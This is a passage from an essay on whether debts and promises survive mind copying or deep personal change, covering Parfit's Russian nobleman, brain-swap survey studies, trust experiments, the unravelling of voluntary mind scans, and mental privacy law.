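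The opposite problem arises with copies who care only about the group. Bostrom and Shulman warn that threats of personal punishment won't deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal. They suggest the law might have to aim its penalties at the group's goals, or at whoever created the group. A clerk who expects to be deleted before a lawsuit begins has little to fear from it, so the client needs a claim against someone who will still be there.

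Lawyers have begun to consider this problem for AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask who should be liable for agents that can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, a legal entity called an "A-corp" that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI agents need computing power and other resources whatever their goals, and they would hold those resources through A-corps. Courts could therefore seize the assets without working out which instance did what.

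An arrangement like this would suit Daniel's client, because her contract would survive any number of deletions. But she should check what the entity owns, because a company with $100 in its account can't pay a $400 refund, even if it clearly owes the money.

### Where people think a debt goes

None of these cases has come before a court, but psychologists have asked people about similar ones. In four of the studies in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023), participants read about surgeons swapping two people's brains, then decided which of the two should meet an obligation that one had taken on before the swap.

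In the earliest of these, 300 Americans read about Jane, who owes $2,000, and Anne, who doesn't. After a car crash, surgeons swap the two women's brains. Participants said how much the bank should take from each woman's old account. The debt was a loan, a promise to a charity or a tax penalty, depending on the version, and this made no clear difference to the answers. Of the 257 who thought somebody should pay, half took everything from the account of the body that had incurred the debt. Only 21% took it all from the account that went with Jane's mind, and the rest divided the payment.

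The researchers repeated the study with 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the American population. They checked whether participants understood that memories went with the brain by asking who would know a bank PIN and remember a spouse's birthday. Among the 77% who answered both questions correctly, 35% thought the person with the offender's mind should pay an entire fine, and 26% thought the person with his body should. For a prison sentence, the figures were 41% and 11%.

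Another 1,500 people took part in a study of why answers differed. Those who believed more strongly in hidden "essences" were more likely to say that a fine followed the body. One such belief is that a heart transplant from a violent criminal might make the recipient violent. Whether the researchers called the operation a brain swap or a body swap made no consistent difference.

Finally, the team compared 679 ordinary participants with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to say that a fine or a work contract stayed with the body. They were also more likely to say that the man himself was wherever his body was (40% compared with 32%).

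*When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, reports that about a third of people thought the obligation followed the body, a similar share thought it followed the mind, and a third group split it. This is a fair summary, but the shares varied a lot with the obligation and the sample. The share who thought it followed the body ranged from 11% for prison to half in the study of Jane and Anne.

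These answers may partly reflect how easy an obligation is to enforce, as well as who owes it. Protzko and colleagues acknowledge that someone might think the debt belongs to the mind and still charge the body, because a bank can check a body more easily. That could explain the professionals' answers, since their work involves enforcing obligations. The researchers doubt it explains all the answers, because people also divided three ways over who should drive the car and who should sleep with the spouse.

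A brain swap also differs from copying because it leaves only one person with Jane's mind, so participants never had to choose between two people who both remember the debt. Still, the results suggest that Ravi couldn't count on a jury to agree about Ann's copy. If Ann had undergone a destructive scan, jurors who judge identity by the body might conclude that nobody was left to pay the debt.

### The Russian and his wife

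People can also change a great deal without being copied. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist.

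In middle age, he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Parfit argues that she could reasonably think he can't:

1. Only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.
2. She made her promise to the young man, who regarded his ideals as essential to him.
3. Those ideals have gone, so in a sense a later self has replaced him.
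4. The man now asking is therefore not the one who received the promise.
5. So he cannot release her.

She is in the same position as someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children, because no one is left who could release her from the promise.

The third step depends on what Parfit calls connectedness, the direct links between two times in a life, such as remembering a particular day or still having an intention formed then. A woman of sixty may have few such links with herself at twenty, even though the chain of psychological continuity never broke. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit compares a person's life to a nation's history. Historians can call medieval and modern England different nations when that is more accurate, though nobody can name the day one replaced the other.

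The wife's promise doesn't hold merely because it said "even if I ask". Parfit imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The husband also differs from a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement, but nothing impairs the husband's.

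Parfit thinks weak connections can also reduce what the *maker* of a promise owes. A lender can guard against changes in himself by asking for a promise to repay "you and all your later selves". It is less clear that a borrower can bind her own later selves, because people can usually promise only on their own behalf. Parfit claims only that his view makes such conclusions more plausible, and he allows that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents. An heir who takes a mortgaged house takes on the mortgage too, so a later self who keeps the house could reasonably be held to its mortgage.

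He also considers an abuse of this idea, in which a man who robbed a bank this morning blames his "past self". Other people can reply that it was him. Parfit adds that talk of a new self may be insincere. A reading scan might help expose that, for instance by showing that a borrower thinks of himself as a new man only when a payment is due.

### Objections to the wife's loyalty

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) accepts for the sake of argument that people can bind only themselves and that only the person who receives a promise can release its maker. He argues that Parfit's story fails in several ways under these assumptions.

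If a later self replaces the young man before he inherits, the estates will belong to that later self, and the young man has no more right to give them away than to give away his neighbour's. Parfit uses the principle about release to hold the wife to her promise, but the companion principle about binding only oneself would have ruled out her husband's signing the document.

Twenty years have probably also weakened the wife's connections with the young woman who made the promise. If the years have made her a new self, she no longer has to keep that promise. Beck adds that she may not even be his wife any more, since on this view her marriage vow was to a man who no longer exists.

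The husband still has many of his memories, habits and plans, and his wife made her promise to the whole young man, including the parts that survive. So he may keep some right to release her, just as she keeps some duty to refuse. Beck thinks nobody knows whether the right and the duty cancel out.

The complaint about the land seems the most damaging to Parfit's example. The landowner's wife may well owe loyalty to the young man, but if the two men are different people, that wouldn't give him authority over the landowner's property. If they are the same person, he has authority over the land, but then the landowner can change his mind. The example works only if they are different people when the landowner asks for release and the same person when he inherits.

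### Instructions to a later self

The same difficulty arises in real life with advance directives, documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Suppose a professor writes that if she ever has severe dementia, doctors should not treat her for pneumonia. Ten years later she has dementia and pneumonia, recognises nobody, and seems to enjoy every day. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should respect her earlier decision, because she had a right to shape her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that they should attend to the patient in front of them, whose interests may be quite different.

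If dementia has changed the professor so much that the patient is someone else, it is hard to see why the professor should decide whether that person gets antibiotics. If they are the same person, the directive is a decision about her own life, and the usual reason for not letting her revoke it is that she has lost the capacity to decide. The Russian hasn't lost that capacity, so his wife has a weaker case for ignoring him than the doctors have for following the directive.

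In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Schelling discusses less drastic changes of mind, in which people's preferences when they act differ from their preferences beforehand. His examples include panic and spending binges. Someone who knows that she will want to spend when she reaches the shop might leave her bank card with a friend that morning. The friend can reasonably refuse to return it until the evening, because the card's owner will probably be grateful by then. The Russian, by contrast, is unlikely ever to be grateful for losing his estates.

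His change of heart might even be an improvement. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that binding commitments let older values prevail over newer ones, and that changing one's values can be a valuable part of moral agency. If the young man had been a fanatic who wanted to leave his land to a private army, few people would want his wife to hold him to that wish after he became gentler.

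Copying would give the wife another option. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as a safeguard, that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could review the effects of a later change and approve or veto it. If the Russian were an emulation, his wife could start a copy from a file saved on the day of her promise and ask the young man whether he releases her. He might agree on learning that the peasants already have land of their own, but he would lack anything his older self had learned by living through the twenty years since.

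### Commitments as part of who someone is

The young Russian says that without his ideals he would no longer exist, and several philosophers have held something close to this. Bernard Williams wrote of "ground projects", which give a person a reason to go on living. Harry Frankfurt thought that what people care about most limits what they can bring themselves to do. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other. Frankfurt thought Luther was constrained by his own will.

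These claims are plausible if they are about character. A pacifist who takes a job selling weapons has lost a defining part of his character, but he may still be the same person. The wife in Parfit's example needs the stronger claim that her husband has been replaced by someone else, because if only his character has changed, he can still release her from her promise.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that even if no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent. At any one moment, a woman who wants both to catch a train and to finish her breakfast has to choose, because she has only one body to act with. Most of what she does also takes time. She can't train as a doctor without treating the person who will sit the final exams as herself. The Pomona College course notes *Korsgaard's Kantian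 view of personal identity* (1999) explain that Korsgaard can accept Parfit's metaphysics and still resist his conclusions about ethics.

Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, replies that concerns such as caring about one's own future do need a metaphysical theory to justify them. Copying makes his reply more pressing. Ann and her copy are two agents because they have two bodies, and each could carry on the plans that Ann made in March. Korsgaard's argument doesn't obviously determine which of them should repay Ravi. It may still count against a copy who benefits from the loan but denies owing the money. If Ann borrowed the $1,000 for a nursing course and the copy now uses the qualification, the copy has taken up Ann's plan and can't easily disown the promise Ann made to get the loan.

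Experiments suggest that many people tie identity to morality. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants about a man who had lost some mental ability after a partial brain transplant. Participants thought he had changed more if he had lost his moral conscience than if he had lost his memories of his life. The following year, Strohminger and Nichols published a survey of people whose relatives had degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character contributed more than memory loss to the family's sense that the patient had become someone else.

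Some moral beliefs may matter more to identity than others. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, found that people expected losing memories or widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, to change a person's identity more than a change in preferences would. The Russian's socialism was not widely shared among landowners, so these findings don't show that most people would regard him as a different person.

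When people in such studies say that someone is "a different person", they may only mean that he no longer acts like himself. Protzko and colleagues tested this by asking 289 Americans about a debt. A woman borrows $10,000 and gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank. She later suffers a head injury, and doctors replace part of her brain. Some participants read that she then forgot how to swim, and others that she lost her moral conscience. They again judged that losing her conscience changed her more. But 87% said that she still had to repay the loan, and 92% that she had to pay the ticket, regardless of which she had lost.

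More than a third of the participants failed a check on whether they had read the story carefully, but the researchers kept them in the analysis and found no significant sign that failing affected the result. The findings suggest that most people separate how much someone has changed from what she owes. In the brain-swap studies, by contrast, people's views about who someone was tended to match their views about who should pay, perhaps because those stories included a second person who could be charged.

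Suppose Ravi had Ann scanned when he lent her the money, and the scan found that she would be ashamed to break her word. She never makes a copy, but a second scan in June finds that she no longer cares about promises at all. If her commitments only describe her character, Ravi has learned that Ann has become a bad risk. If they are part of what makes her Ann, he may have learned that the person who borrowed the money no longer exists, and that someone else now has her flat and bank account. It would be perverse to let that cancel the debt, because the less a borrower cared about keeping her word, the better her excuse for breaking it would be.

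The Russian's wife has more reason to care about such a result, because her question is about loyalty. Two scans taken twenty years apart could show her how many of her husband's memories, affections and ideals had survived. If the second scan showed that he still believed the land should go to the peasants and was only frightened of being poor, she could refuse him on the grounds that the man she made her promise to still existed. If it showed no trace of the belief, she would still have to decide whether he could lose his politics and remain the person she married.

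## What happens to trust when minds can be checked

If the Russian's wife asked to scan her husband's mind, he might reply that she evidently no longer trusted him. She could answer that she would trust him more after seeing the result. Who is right depends on what trust is, and philosophers usually begin by distinguishing it from reliance.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, she observed, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Similarly, a woman whose clock stops may miss her train, but the clock hasn't betrayed her. Baier thought that trusting a person means relying on his good will, and accepting that he could do harm if he turned out to have none.

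In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Holton says that someone who trusts another person is ready to feel betrayed if that person lets her down. His example is a drama class in which a student closes her eyes and falls, relying on the others to catch her. He thinks she can decide to trust them before she believes they will catch her.

A lender who scans a borrower's mind might rely on him without trusting him. If he passed the scan and then refused to pay, her reaction would show whether she had also trusted him. If she felt that he had wronged her, she had trusted him, but if she complained only to the company that made the scanner, she had merely relied on him, as people rely on a clock.

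### Whether asking for a scan ends trust

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about it on the way up. On this account, a wife who asks for a scan of her husband's mind has started to question him, so she no longer fully trusts him, whatever the scan shows.

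Charles Fried gave a different reason in *Privacy* (1968). He considered offenders who may leave prison if they wear a device that lets the authorities monitor them. Fried thought nobody could really trust a man in this position, because he has no chance to misbehave unobserved. For the same reason, he can't show that he deserves trust.

Fried's argument applies better to constant monitoring than to a single scan. A husband who passes a scan on Monday can still deceive his wife on Tuesday, and she has to accept that he might. Having evidence also doesn't usually rule out trust. People trust old friends more than strangers largely because they have seen how their friends behave. In her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people place their trust well by asking questions, not by accepting things blindly. If a scan found that the husband loved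 his wife and would hate to deceive her, she would have evidence of the good will that Baier says trust depends on.

Baier also held that trust is morally sound only if it would survive each person learning what the other relies on. Suppose a man feels sure of his wife's fidelity because he thinks she is too timid to leave him. If a scan showed her his reason, she might well prove him wrong.

Baier compared trust to a fragile plant, which may not survive an inspection of its roots even if they were healthy. The harm may come from asking for the check, whatever it finds. A woman who learns by chance that her husband turned down an affair has no reason to trust him less, but if she learns it from a detective she hired, he may find it hard to forgive her. Philosophy can't settle how much harm a request does, but economists have measured something similar with a much milder form of checking.

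### What control cost in the laboratory

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired each "agent" with a "principal". The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give the principal, who received two points for every one given. The principal could first either set a minimum gift or leave the agent free, and agents stated what they would give in each case. A selfish agent would give as little as possible, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set the minimum.

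| Minimum the principal could set | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. A principal who required five points earned about 24 on average, compared with about 50 for one who set no minimum. A minimum of 20 lowered the principal's earnings only slightly, because it forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for most of what the others held back.

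Most of the agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom. The distrust seems to have mattered, because agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of ten points than when the principal chose it. The experimenters' minimum revealed nothing about the principal's opinion of the agent.

Later results were weaker. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the experiment with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not by enough to leave the person who imposed it worse off. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed, and suggest that a country's institutions might affect how its people respond to control.

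Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that control backfired. Workers returned kindness, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on their results. Paying for results is a gentler form of control than setting a minimum, though, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the original one.

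Imposing a minimum, like asking for a scan, may reveal doubts about the other person. But the agents disliked the restriction as well as the distrust, and a scan restricts nothing. A scan also lets an honest man prove his honesty, which the agents had no chance to do. However, it exposes his private thoughts, and he may mind that far more than a rule about ten points. The experiments also involved anonymous strangers, who had no relationship to damage. The results make it plausible that some honest people would resent a scan, like the man who stops caring about his debt once his sister scans him, but they can't show how many would or how strongly.

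A scan may be less insulting if it applies to everyone or if both parties take it. A bank that scans every borrower singles no one out, just as few travellers take offence at an airport metal detector. In a later variant of the experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. Likewise, a couple might take less offence if they scanned each other.

### Where the trust goes

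Suppose a man promises his sister that he will stop gambling, and installs software that blocks betting sites on his phone. She checks that it works and that he can't remove it. She no longer has to trust his willpower when he is using that phone, but she still has to trust that he hasn't bought another one and that he won't walk to the betting shop.

Her check has a *mechanism*, the blocking software, and a *context*, everything else that has to be true for the blocked phone to mean that her brother has stopped gambling. She can test the mechanism thoroughly, but for the context she has to rely on what she knows of him and his habits.

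A lender who uses a brain scanner has to trust the people who built the machine and the program that interprets its measurements, and anyone who has had access to either since. She also needs to know that the recording is of this borrower and was made today. Testing helps, but it can't remove all doubt. Even the programs that mathematicians use to check proofs have contained errors that let false proofs through. Mathematicians can guard against this by running a proof through several independently written checkers, and a lender could use scanners from two rival manufacturers. That would catch a fault in one machine, but not a mistake about the brain that both manufacturers had made.

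Someone also has to turn the scan's output into a verdict. In the Semrau case, the founder of the company that sold the scans judged them. A borrower who chooses and pays his own analyst can try several and show the lender only the favourable report. If the lender pays, the analyst may prefer to fail doubtful borrowers, since she will hear about those who passed and defaulted but not about those she failed who would have repaid.

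Even with an honest analyst and a perfect machine, a scan can mislead a lender who lacks context. A borrower might sincerely intend to repay a loan with money he plans to embezzle from his employer. The scan would accurately show that he intends to repay, but the police might later question the lender. To avoid this, she would have to think to ask how he planned to get the money.

A lender may be better off trusting a mind-scanner than trusting a stranger, because she can first test the scanner on a thousand people whose honesty she already knows about. But her risks are then no longer separate. If cheats discover how to fool the scanner, every loan she makes is in danger.

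### How a voluntary scan becomes hard to refuse

So far a borrower who dislikes all this can apparently just say no. That may not remain a real option for long.

Suppose a lender charges each borrower a fee equal to her expected loss on the loan. Five people apply, and the true expected losses are $100 for Maya, $200 for Oscar, $300 for Priya, $400 for Sam and $500 for Tess. Each applicant knows their own figure, but the lender knows only the range, so she charges everyone the average of $300. Then she offers a free, accurate scan to anyone who wants one.

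1. Maya accepts, and her fee falls from $300 to $100.
2. The other four have an average expected loss of $350, so the lender raises their fee to $350. Oscar accepts the scan and pays $200.
3. The average for the remaining three is $400. Priya accepts and pays $300.
4. The fee for Sam and Tess would now be $450. Sam accepts and pays $400.
5. Tess is the only one left, so the lender knows that her figure is $500 and charges her $500 whether or not she has the scan.

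Economists call this process unravelling. Scanning is voluntary, but Tess's refusal reveals as much as a scan would. Priya has let a stranger scan her mind to keep paying the $300 she paid before the scanner arrived. The five still pay $1,500 in total. The scan would do more good if the $300 fee had been keeping Maya from borrowing.

The law professor Scott Peppet applied this reasoning to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). One of his examples was car insurers that offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Careful drivers have a reason to sign up first, and eventually an insurer may wonder what the others are hiding. Peppet argued that privacy law focused on businesses that gather information without permission and paid too little attention to people who hand it over because refusing would look bad.

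Unravelling can stop before it reaches the last person. One reason is that scans have drawbacks, including being unpleasant. If each borrower would pay $120 to avoid a scan, Maya and Oscar would still accept one, because they save $200 and $150. Priya would save only $100, so she would refuse, and the fee for the three unscanned borrowers would settle at $400. Priya would in effect pay $100 for her privacy, and Tess would save $100 by being charged the same fee as Priya.

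People who refuse a scan are also better protected if some others have innocent reasons for refusing. Suppose five more borrowers have the same range of expected losses but can't enter the scanner because they have pacemakers, and the lender can't tell who they are. Maya, Oscar and Priya would still accept the scan. Everyone else would be charged about $343, and Sam would rather pay that than reveal that he should pay $400. But the safest borrower with a pacemaker would also pay $343, when her fee should be $100.

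Unravelling also depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence, which they don't always do. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players could reveal a number or withhold it, and they tended to withhold low ones. The players who had to guess the hidden numbers were not suspicious enough, so those who withheld often benefited. If a scanner were no more accurate than present lie detectors, honest people might also refuse for fear of a false result, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of dishonesty.

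The law can also stop the process, but requiring consent isn't enough, because Maya consents gladly. A better model is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which the United States passed in 1988. It bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing workers who refuse. Employers also can't use the results of a test taken elsewhere, so an honest applicant gains nothing by volunteering one. The Act's broad definition of a lie detector would probably cover a brain scanner. However, the Act exempts government employers and makes exceptions for some security and drug companies and for investigations of theft.

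### Mental privacy and the law

People who want stronger protection often start from the difference between having a thought and acting on it. An exhausted father may imagine walking out on his family without seriously considering it. If a scan detected that thought, he could have trouble explaining it in a custody dispute. People also need to try out ideas they may later reject, and they might avoid some subjects entirely if others could inspect their thoughts. James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people maintain different kinds of relationship partly by controlling who knows what about them. For example, a woman may tell her doctor things she would never tell her employer.

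These reasons don't support a right never to have one's mind read. Shen points out in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* (2013) that people read each other's minds constantly. Parents work out from the chocolate on a child's hands that he is lying about the biscuits, and jurors decide what a defendant intended. Shen therefore thinks it is more helpful to ask when the law should treat evidence from a brain scanner differently from other evidence about what someone was thinking than to ask whether the government can read people's minds against their will, since he thinks it obviously can.

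Shen advised Americans not to panic. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Fifth prevents the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. He concluded that both would probably protect suspects from compulsory brain scans, though he thought the protection might work differently in parole decisions, employee screening and national defence. He worried more about officials and private companies misinterpreting brain data than about them secretly collecting it.

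The Fifth Amendment may not protect people from forced brain scans, because the Supreme Court held in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that taking a suspect's blood doesn't make him testify against himself. A brain scan is a physical test like a blood draw, but it reveals what a person thinks, as an answer to a question would. More importantly, both amendments restrain only the government, so they wouldn't stop a lender or a suspicious husband from asking for a scan.

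Legislators have begun to regulate private companies as well. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets.

In the United States, at least four states have extended their privacy laws to data from the nervous system. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025, though Connecticut's changes are due to take effect in July 2026. These laws rely mainly on giving people notice, asking for their consent or letting them limit how a company uses the data. Colorado's law covers such data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. It might therefore not apply to a lender who already knows a borrower's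 name and scans him only to check whether he is sincere.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, insists on explicit consent, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on how each country acts on it.

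Most of these measures would help a person whose headset secretly recorded her, but they would do much less for Tess, because the lender openly offers her a scan that everyone else has accepted. She needs something closer to the polygraph law, which prohibits such offers.

### The case for letting people prove they are sincere

Such a ban would also harm some innocent people. DNA tests have freed hundreds of people whom American juries had wrongly convicted, but many crimes leave no DNA. Suppose a man was home alone when somebody robbed his neighbour, and a witness mistakenly identifies him as the robber. He can only deny it, which a guilty man would also do. If an accurate scan could show that he was telling the truth, it would be cruel to deny him the scan to protect other suspects' privacy.

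Verifying sincerity could also help people whom others distrust for bad reasons. Lenders and juries without scanners judge sincerity by accent, eye contact and reputation. A nervous man may seem to be lying, and a recent immigrant may have nobody nearby to vouch for her. Both might prefer an accurate scan to a stranger's first impression.

The stakes are higher between countries. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Saddam Hussein's government denied having weapons of mass destruction. The denial was essentially true, but the American government didn't believe it. A scan of Saddam that his enemies trusted might have weakened the case for a war that killed well over 100,000 people. Showing that he was sincere would not have been enough, though, because a dictator's subordinates may lie to him about what weapons he has.

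Saddam Hussein might not have agreed to a mind scan. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had been afraid of looking weak to Iran. Public proof that he had no weapons of mass destruction could have reassured the United States but encouraged Iran. He might have accepted a scan whose result only the Americans would see, but he would have had to trust them to keep it secret.

For the man accused of robbery, a sensible compromise might be to let suspects offer a scan but never hold a refusal against them. American courts already treat silence similarly. Since *Griffin v. California* (1965), prosecutors may not tell a jury that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. That rule would be harder to make work for scans. If innocent defendants routinely produced them, jurors would soon notice who hadn't, even if nobody in court could mention it.
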